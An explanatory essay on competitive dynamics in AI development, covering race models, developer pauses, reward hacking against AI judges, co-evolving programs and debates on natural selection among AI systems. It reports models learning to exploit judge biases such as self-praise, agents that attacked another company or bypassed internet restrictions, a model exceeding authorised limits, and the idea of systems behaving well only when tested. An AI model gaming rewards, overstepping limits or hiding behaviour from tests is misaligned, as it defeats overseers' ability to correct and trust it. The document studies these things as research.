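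A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing about either team's capability, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and since it wins half the time, this subtracts 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

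For n teams, the stable safety level is μ/(e·n), capped at 1, which is complete safety. In the example, each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 under complete safety to 0.25, the same halving as in the two-plant contest. The race is wasteful for the teams themselves, even without counting the harm a disaster would do to others.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ = 1. At that value, dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

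| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, though there are exceptions when teams know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes bigger risks to stay ahead. A larger μ reduces the danger because skipping precautions then helps a team much less than capability does.

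The model fits today's developers imperfectly. It assumes one winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter, but the lead keeps changing hands, and a careless developer in third place can also cause harm. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas Amodei claims that it can help a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, this would weaken the incentive to cut precautions, but the evidence is his own account of his company.

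The model's finding about knowledge covers only knowledge of capability, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from letting outside inspectors into AI companies. Inspectors could also find out how careful each company is, and a company that can see its rivals taking precautions has less reason to drop its own. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it hard for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

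### People racing and incentives to race

Competitors who behave as if they are in a race may be mistaken about what is good for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make the event a chess tournament.

Her other image is of cities racing to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Suppose treasure is worth 100 to a city and soldiers would do 300 worth of damage. The city gains on average from pulling in the horse if the chance of soldiers is below 25%. At 40%, it loses 60 on average, even if every other city is pulling in a horse too.

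Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that two common excuses for racing depend on developers' incentives, not on their behaviour. Developers say they must move fast even at great risk to other people, and that seeking agreement with rivals is pointless because the rivals will never stop. Both excuses fail if racing is bad for the racers themselves, since rivals who understood this would want to stop.

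The Armstrong model includes both real races and situations in which racing would be a mistake. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capability, a team gains by cutting its precautions from 0.8. With an enmity of 0.5, each team does best with complete safety, so rushing would be a mistake. Whether AI developers are in a real race therefore depends on how bad they think a rival's win would be and how likely they think a disaster is.

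Amodei says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is a reason to think the race is real. His claim is about enmity between states, and it supports racing only if the democracies' own AI is likely to be safe. The cities in Grace's image could also lose a great deal if an enemy found real treasure. She acknowledges this but doesn't weigh it against the danger of the soldiers.

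### Stopping alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy rests on the premise that no developer can safely stop alone. Mowshowitz finds a similar view in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company commits to admitting outside evaluators on its own, but to slowing down only if the whole industry does.

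Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI held back work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals.

| Period | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and other work in which its most capable models use tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
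| November to January | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause came after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September pause came after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The same month, OpenAI shelved the release of a new version of Astra that had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI appears to have made these decisions because it found hidden dangers in its own systems, so stopping was probably in its interest whatever its rivals did.

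Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay and describes it as a way to hold the company to a higher standard of security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stays in the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

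Anthropic's share listing came 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check that anything was postponed. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* describes that release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI. Smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

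Some evidence points the other way. Tech Trenches itself notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic has also transferred dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

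The record of 2026 shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks, and delay a release for months, without dropping out of the race, but not that it could stop altogether. If Anthropic stopped all its work, it would still face enormous bills for the computing power it has committed to buy, while its sales fell.

How long American companies could pause together depends largely on China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a joint American pause of seven months would use up the average lead. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers have been learning from American models, because a pause would leave them less to learn from.

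Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development rather than months. He thinks this probably requires an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

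### Agreeing to slow down

Unlike the wheat that breeders shortened, AI developers can ask for limits on themselves and have done so. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei within hours.

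Staff at the leading laboratories have also pressed for restraint in an open letter (see the discussion linked in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The letter puts pressure on managers but doesn't bind any company. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

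On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days voluntarily, though it exempts safety work and decides for itself what qualifies. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before passing each threshold.

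A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than the median model's time in the lead, so a company that adopted it alone could expect to lose its place. If every company waited the same length of time, the order would stay roughly the same, just as the same bulls would win if all antlers shrank by half. This is why Amodei wants a law rather than a promise. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but no new laws had passed by early December.

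Rules that apply equally to all developers can still favour some of them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments more easily than small ones. The plan might therefore protect the leaders from smaller rivals. Safety advocates answer that small models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

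Companies that agree with each other to slow down also risk antitrust lawsuits. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed in public to "pace the frontier", as Law360 reports in *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. These users are like the shops' customers, who lose something when all the shops close earlier. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

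An agreement to take more precautions and an agreement to charge higher prices both reduce competition, and an outsider may find them hard to tell apart. They differ in what the companies give up. In the Armstrong model, teams that agree on complete safety lose no sales to one another and avoid a disaster that would harm everyone. In the contest with a benefit of 0.6, developers that agreed to spend less would make themselves and their users worse off.

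## AI systems shaped by raters and by rival systems

Developers compete through the models they train, and much of that training works by selection. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a rater scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more common. A feature that earns high scores spreads through a model's answers much as an ornament spreads when it attracts mates. Whether the feature can run away depends on how the rater's taste changes.

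### Raters whose taste changes with the model

Fisher's runaway requires parents to pass on the preference together with the preferred trait. When people rate AI answers, no such link exists. A rater who gives flattering answers high scores makes the next model more flattering, but doesn't increase the number of people who like flattery. Raters' tastes might still shift as they read more AI answers, as female crickets' tastes shift with the songs they hear. Raters could get used to a habit in the answers or tire of it.

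Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model to predict their judgements and use it to score answers. Its predictions are imperfect. In the tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which isolated superficial features of answers, such a model disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time. But the scoring model's preferences, however distorted, stay the same while the main model trains. Developers also use ordinary language models as judges, and whether their preferences stay the same depends on which model does the judging.

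| Who scores the answers | What happens to the rater's taste as the model changes | Fisher's condition |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing, unless reading the answers changes it | Not met |
| A fixed AI judge | Nothing | Not met |
| An AI judge retrained on the model's newer answers | It changes with the new training data | Partly met |
| The model itself, updated every round | It changes with the model | Met |

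*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a version of the last arrangement. The model scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that it would write that answer, so the answers it already tends to give get the highest scores. The preference and the trait are then the same quantity, so they always change together.

Suppose 55% of a model's answers open with a summary. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer, with or without a summary, by the probability that the judge assigns to that kind, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The judge is either a frozen copy of the original model or the current model.

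| Round | Answers with a summary, frozen judge | Answers with a summary, model judges itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 83% |
| 4 | 73% | 96% |

The frozen judge multiplies the odds that an answer has a summary by the same 1.22 every round. The self-judging model squares those odds each round, so the growth speeds up. As in Lande's equations, the process can just as easily run in the other direction, and a model that began with summaries in 45% of its answers would soon write almost none. The loop improves a model if its more common answers are also its better ones, and otherwise it only entrenches a habit. Growth stops when every answer has a summary, as Fisher's process stops when every male has the ornament.

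### Judges that score their own family

Most developers do not train a model purely on its own scores. A weaker form of the problem could still arise if AI judges favour answers from models like themselves, and each new judge is built from models that earlier judges helped train. Several studies since 2024 have reported that language models favour their own answers.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues suspected that much of this was confusion. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. They reran four earlier sets of experiments, using 9 datasets and 16 models. Wherever a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model and asked the judge again. A preference for its own work should disappear in the second test, while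 confusion should remain.

The table gives some of their results. The last column is the difference between the two tests, in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Open-ended questions | 39.1% | 6.8 |
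| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Open-ended questions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Open-ended questions | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Open-ended questions | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | Open-ended questions | 22.3% | 11.9 |

About half of the reported preferences lost statistical significance under this control, and 44% of the experiments showed no preference or a reversed one. The remaining preference is smaller but real. The larger Qwen models were better at rejecting their own bad answers, but more of their remaining errors came from favouring their own work. This result comes from one family of models on one task, so it may not hold for today's much larger judges.

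In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the judge's writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that they and other models had picked from a shared list. When the judges did not know who had picked a set, they did not favour their own, and after controls they slightly favoured the others'. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Developers can avoid that bias by leaving labels out.

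A model acting as a judge may favour answers from similar models as well as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models that behave like them or belong to the same family.

All these experiments measure a judge at one moment. A judge that always adds five points to answers from its own model family distorts a ranking, but its preference for any feature of those answers does not grow. To see whether such a preference, or the feature it favors, grows, researchers have to track a model during training.

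### What grows when a model trains against an AI judge

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. A cheap AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria such as "well-organized", and the reward was the share the answer met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another company, 20 times as expensive to run, marked each model's answers to a separate set of questions.

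On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

A fixed bias can't produce this pattern. If the weaker judge gave every answer 30 points too many, the two curves would rise and fall together. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, and its errors might change as the model changes, but Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had collapsed into similar templates. So the model's habits became more exaggerated even though the judge's preferences stayed the same. When Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, the final score on the scientific questions was about 53%. Varying the criteria seems to make them harder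 to exploit.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge that scored their models' answers, so they knew what to look for. The judge scored an answer's quality, then added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained a model on each of the four features in two tasks, and in six of the eight combinations the model learned to exploit the bias. They then tested some of the models without the bonus.

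| Training | Score on instruction-following test | Score on health test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge that rewards certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Judge that rewards self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training against the judge that rewarded self-praise left the model worse at both tasks than it had been with no training at all.

The growth was fast once it began, and in five of the six cases the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The bonus was all or nothing, so an answer with ten instances of self-praise got the same bonus as an answer with one. As with the ornament in the two-gene model, the feature became more common, but nothing rewarded a more extreme version of it.

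In the instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the bias towards certain words around step 116 and the bias towards self-praise only around step 478. Wang and colleagues think this is because the favoured words already tended to appear in good answers, while self-praise tended to appear in bad ones. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as they do, even before the model has learned that the feature itself is rewarded.

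*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. In one training step, a trait's average across a model's answers changes by the covariance between the trait and the reinforcement, which is how much more or less likely training makes each answer. Suppose half of a model's answers end with a polite phrase, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If training makes correct answers 20% more likely and wrong ones 20% less likely, polite endings rise from 50% to 52% of answers, even though training rewarded only correctness. The preference in Lande's second equation grows in the same way.

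One such habit, ChatGPT's frequent mention of goblins, reached the public. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to the other personalities.

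The habit looks like a runaway because it grew over several generations of models, but the preference for goblins did not grow with it. OpenAI's employees became more concerned as the goblins became more frequent. The company withdrew the personality in March and also removed the faulty reward.

Retraining the judge can also counteract a bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained the judge on comparisons that included the newest model's answers, then trained the original model again against the new judge. In the first rounds, the share of answers with an unwanted feature climbed towards 100%. By the fifth round, training had much less effect on that share. Nearly all the newest answers had the feature by then, so comparing them gave the judge no information about it. The preference in the two-gene model stops spreading for the same reason once every male has the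 ornament. The correction also led to smaller gains in answer quality.

The closest parallel to runaway selection occurs in models that judge themselves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a 2024 study in which training a model on its own scores amplified its preference for its own answers, and a 2025 study in which political bias grew over repeated cycles of self-improvement.

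A feature can spread without any change in the rater's taste, as summaries did under the frozen judge in the example above, so growth alone doesn't prove a runaway. To test for one, researchers could train two copies of a model, one that judges its own outputs and one scored by a frozen judge, and measure after every round how common a feature is and how strongly each judge rewards it. In a runaway, the self-judging model would reward the feature more strongly each round, and the feature would spread faster than in the other copy. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, so they support the claim that features grow more exaggerated under a fixed taste, but they don't yet show Fisher's runaway.

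### Programs that fight in Core War

Some AI systems train against rivals instead of raters. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs run in the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. The programs can't run anywhere else, so the game is a safe place to study such contests.

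The procedure begins with one program. In the first round, the language model writes variations on existing programs, the simulator tests them, and the best becomes the first champion. In each later round, the search looks for a new program that does well against all the earlier champions together. To avoid getting stuck, the search keeps the best program of each type of behaviour, not just the best overall.

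Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved program won or drew. But the evolved programs were specialists, and on average each one beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human-written programs.

They then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs that had not been used to evolve them. As the number of rounds increased, champions could beat or draw with a steadily larger share of the human-written programs. One champion, which the researchers chose as an example of a strong program, beat 80% of them.

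The programs improved in general, not only against their past rivals. Testing them against opponents from outside the race is stricter than testing them against earlier champions, which a program could beat just by exploiting their particular weaknesses. The experiment with water fleas and bacteria from the Belgian pond could not include such a test, because every opponent came from the same race.

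The gains are little evidence of skill at anything else, because the human-written programs belong to the same small game. The race was also one-sided, since old champions stayed as they were. As the rounds went on, each new opponent made less difference to the total. This steadies the search but makes it unlike competition in a forest or a pond, where every competitor keeps changing.

Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behavior, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of insects and mammals, which evolved separately. The tendency was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined results from many runs.

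Core War does not meet the test for a wasteful race. The programs still running at each moment share a fixed amount of fitness, so their rewards are positional. But fighting harder carries no penalty of its own, so a program would save nothing by holding back.

### Opponents that go round in circles

Digital Red Queen also produced cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training each new program against champions from the previous ten rounds, instead of only the latest champion, cut the number of cycles by 77%. When a search tests new programs only against recent ones, rediscovering an old strategy can look like progress.

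Rock-paper-scissors shows why. If most players choose rock, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again, and no player becomes better at the game. The stable outcome is for everyone to choose each move a third of the time. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) evolves two populations of simple players against each other in this game and others. Its measure of distance is zero when the players choose the three moves equally often.

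Plain evolution made the result slightly worse, increasing the distance from about 0.079 to 0.088. When Shi and colleagues scored players partly on how they did against a reference player that the method replaced only occasionally, the distance fell to 0.0005. The reference player serves the same purpose as the long history in Core War. But in a version with 1,000 moves instead of three, the method barely reduced the distance. These players were also far simpler than language models, so the result shows that co-trained opponents can fail to make progress, but not how often large AI systems do.

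Opponents that train together can also escalate. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), an attacker sends units across a board towards four defenders, and both sides learn. After 500 games, the attacker sent units down both sides of the board in 94% of games, compared with 10% for an attacker that moved at random. The defenders learned to spread out in response. Neither side developed these tactics much when it trained against a random opponent. But Hill compares the trained players with random ones, so we can't tell from the figures whether the two sides returned to old tactics during training.

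All three studies leave open whether AI systems outside the laboratory show Red Queen dynamics. The most likely place to find them is computer security, where both attackers and defenders now use language models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a procedure like theirs could help defenders test their systems before deploying them. Unlike programs in Core War, real attackers and defenders spend money and effort, so a race between them could be wasteful in a way the game is not.

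### Natural selection among AI systems

So far the selecting has been done by raters, simulators and researchers. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a broader selection will act on AI systems whatever their makers intend. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

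1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits.
2. **Retention.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions do not require genes. Developers sell many different models, build new ones from old ones, and copy successful designs. Web browsers already evolve this way, as rivals copy the features that attract users.

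Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions, for example, kill cubs that other males have fathered. An AI agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so companies that use the first agent may beat their rivals. He argues that even if some developers build agents that put people first, others will build agents that don't, and those will spread. Because AI generations can be very short, he expects this to happen far faster than in nature. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and describes AIs as behaving selfishly when they help to develop successors that are more intelligent but harder for people to understand.

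### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 came from OpenAI's decisions about what to build, test and release, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

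In their view, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, which weakens the gradual build-up of traits within a lineage.

They acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI. But they dispute the claim that AI will become selfish even though nobody wants it to.

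Competition between companies doesn't change their conclusion. Airlines and nuclear power companies compete, and both industries have become much safer because customers and regulators punish accidents. AI differs from both because it has so many uses and its own engineers find it hard to understand. But breeders got most of what they wanted without knowing anything about DNA, though they occasionally produced something harmful, such as a poisonous potato.

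The reply is weak because domestication works only if the breeder can see the trait, as the potato shows, and AI developers often can't. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from "unconscious selection", in which people change a population without meaning to. The goblins and the models that learned to praise themselves both fit that description.

### How well developers must see

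Suppose 10% of the AI systems on the market have a harmful trait that makes companies copy them 20% more often than the others. In each generation, developers' tests catch some of these systems, and the developers withdraw them.

| Share of harmful systems caught per generation | Change in the odds of the trait per generation | What happens to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.2 | Reaches half of all systems after 13 generations |
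| 10% | × 1.08 | Reaches half after 29 generations |
| 50% | × 0.6 | Falls below 1% after five generations |

If a harmful trait makes a system spread 1.2 times as much, developers have to catch at least 16.7% of the systems with the trait to keep it from becoming more common, because 1.2 × (1 − 0.167) is about 1. If the trait doubled a system's spread, they would have to catch at least half. Hendrycks and the two philosophers therefore disagree about how much harmful traits help a system spread and how often developers catch them, both of which researchers could in principle measure.

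A system that already acts selfishly, and can tell when it is being tested, might behave well only during tests, which would make its selfishness harder for developers to correct. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers managing to correct it. Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect that.

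In Wang and colleagues' training experiments, an unwanted habit became common while the scores used to train the model kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the training was going well. But the experiments involved self-praise and favoured words, not self-preservation, and each was confined to one training run under researchers who knew what to look for.

### What would favour each side

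Hendrycks's case would be stronger if a trait that developers test for and try to remove, such as deceiving testers, became more common from one generation of released models to the next. Evidence that companies with looser limits on their AI agents take customers from stricter ones would also support him. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause to avoid falling behind competitors, which is a small piece of evidence of this kind, though it concerns a company's rules rather than a trait of its models.

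The domestication view would be stronger if unwanted traits kept getting rarer as tests improved, and if customers left developers whose systems misbehaved. OpenAI's removal of the goblin reward supports it, as does the company's decision to shelve a version of Astra that had exceeded its limits in tests. But the developer noticed the problem in both cases, so they are not evidence about traits that nobody noticed. To estimate how many of those there are, researchers have to plant some, as Wang and colleagues did, and count how many the usual tests find.

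The clearest evidence against domestication would be AI systems that copy themselves and compete for computing power without anyone's approval. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be a grave danger. They doubt that selection would be blind even then, because an intelligent system might plan its successors as carefully as a breeder does, but to serve its own aims.

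## Whether wasteful races refute the case for unsteered competition

Hendrycks treats selection among AI systems as a danger, while the online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc) treats it as a reason to leave AI development to competition. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. In a discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalls that the founders bonded over mocking AI safety advocates and others who "seek to control our lives".

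The dispute continues. In *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen*, a German newspaper article from September 2026, Brühl writes that the fear of AI endangering humanity has become mainstream and conflicts with the accelerationists' wish to unleash technology. Verdon still argues his side in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 Manifold interview with a chapter titled "Accelerate or Die".

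### The argument from selection

Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a post from July 2022, starts with thermodynamics. He claims that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy, and that life, evolution and intelligence are all examples. States and companies are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that sends resources wherever they help civilization grow. His case for leaving AI alone has three premises:

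1. **Selection.** Competition is better than central control at finding what works.
2. **Value.** What works is good, or leads to good.
3. **Steering.** Anyone who tried to direct the process would do worse.

He supports the selection premise with Fisher's fundamental theorem, and concludes from it that a society must maintain variety to stay adaptable. He appeals to the "will of the universe" for the value premise, by which he means a tendency towards larger and smarter civilizations. His case against steering is that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and suppress variety to make it easier to control. He adds that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below.

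### What Fisher's theorem does not promise

Suppose two kinds of firm each have half the customers in a market. One kind is growing by 20% a year and the other is shrinking by 20%, so the average growth factor is 1 and the variance is 0.04. A year later the growing firms have 60% of the customers. If both kinds kept their growth factors, the average would now be 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, a rise equal to the variance, as the theorem predicts.

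The calculation in Fisher's theorem is the same whether the growing firms make better products or only run louder advertisements. If the number of customers is fixed, the firms' average growth factor can't stay above 1. The theorem doesn't show this limit because it includes the gain from selection that Frank and Slatkin describe but leaves out the loss from a worsening environment. It supports the claim that competition selects whatever beats its rivals, which is weaker than the claim that it selects whatever helps civilization grow.

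Selection also reduces the variety that Beff wants to maintain. After ten years at these rates, the growing firms would have 98% of the customers and the variance would be less than a tenth of what it was, unless new kinds of firm kept appearing. A government that breaks up a dominant company is steering the market, and may make it more varied.

### Frank's hawks and elk

In *The Darwin Economy*, a talk on his book of the same name, Robert Frank (2011) argues against the value premise while conceding to believers in free markets that markets are competitive and people are rational. He adds only that many rewards depend on rank, as when a teacher grades on a curve.

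One of his examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Ice hockey players usually skate without helmets when they have the choice, because they see and hear a little better that way. Yet in secret ballots they vote, often unanimously, for a rule requiring helmets. Each player gains an edge by taking his helmet off, but once they all do, the edge disappears and they all risk head injuries.

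Frank sees the same pattern in dangerous jobs. A parent with a median income who wants an average school for his children must outbid half of the other parents for a house near one. He can earn extra money by taking a riskier job. If other parents do the same, house prices rise and the same half of the children attend the worse schools. Frank thinks this explains why countries regulate safety at work even where workers understand the risks.

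Frank thinks competition can do good as well as harm. In an essay adapted from his book, he contrasts elk antlers with the eyesight of hawks, which spread because sharp-eyed hawks caught more prey and which, he says, made hawks more effective as a species. He sees the good that consumer markets reliably do as a special case, like the hawks' eyesight, of a process that can also do harm.

A writer at Savage Minds (2011), an anthropology blog, objects that Frank misreads Darwin, since elk antlers are a case of sexual selection. The writer is right about the antlers, but Frank's point still holds because trees race for height without competing for mates.

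Frank's example of a trait that helps the whole species, the hawk's keen eyesight, is less secure than he suggests. Suppose an island can feed 100,000 mice. Each mouse adds one more per year when the island is nearly empty, and this rate falls steadily to zero as the island fills. If hawks keep the mice at 50,000, the mice replace 25,000 a year, which feeds 25 hawks that each eat 1,000. If sharper eyesight lets hawks survive where mice are scarcer, and the mice fall to 20,000, they replace only 16,000 a year, which feeds 16 hawks. Whether a trait helps a population depends on what limits the population, so nobody can tell whether a trait is helpful like the hawk's eyesight or wasteful like the elk's antlers by looking at the trait alone.

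### Alexander's and Bostrom's wider versions

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander extends the argument to anything people value. He describes rats that arrive on an empty island and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food leave more young than the others, until no rat makes art. He argues that in any competition for one thing, those who sacrifice something else to get more of it prosper, and the rest must do the same or disappear. In the end, everyone has the same rank as before but has lost whatever they gave up.

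Alexander's 14 examples are not all wasteful races. Countries that match each other's military spending may well be in one. Agriculture, another of his examples, spread because farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, but farming would have fed more people per hectare even with no rivals to displace. If farming made lives worse, as Alexander suspects, it raised population fitness and lowered welfare. That would also count against the value premise, though not because competitors' efforts cancelled out.

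Alexander thinks four things have spared people the worst of this: plentiful resources, the physical limits of bodies and machines, the need for companies and politicians to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Coffee growers, for instance, can't let quality fall because buyers would notice. But if a new pesticide raised yields and made drinkers ill without their knowing the cause, growers who used it would undercut the rest.

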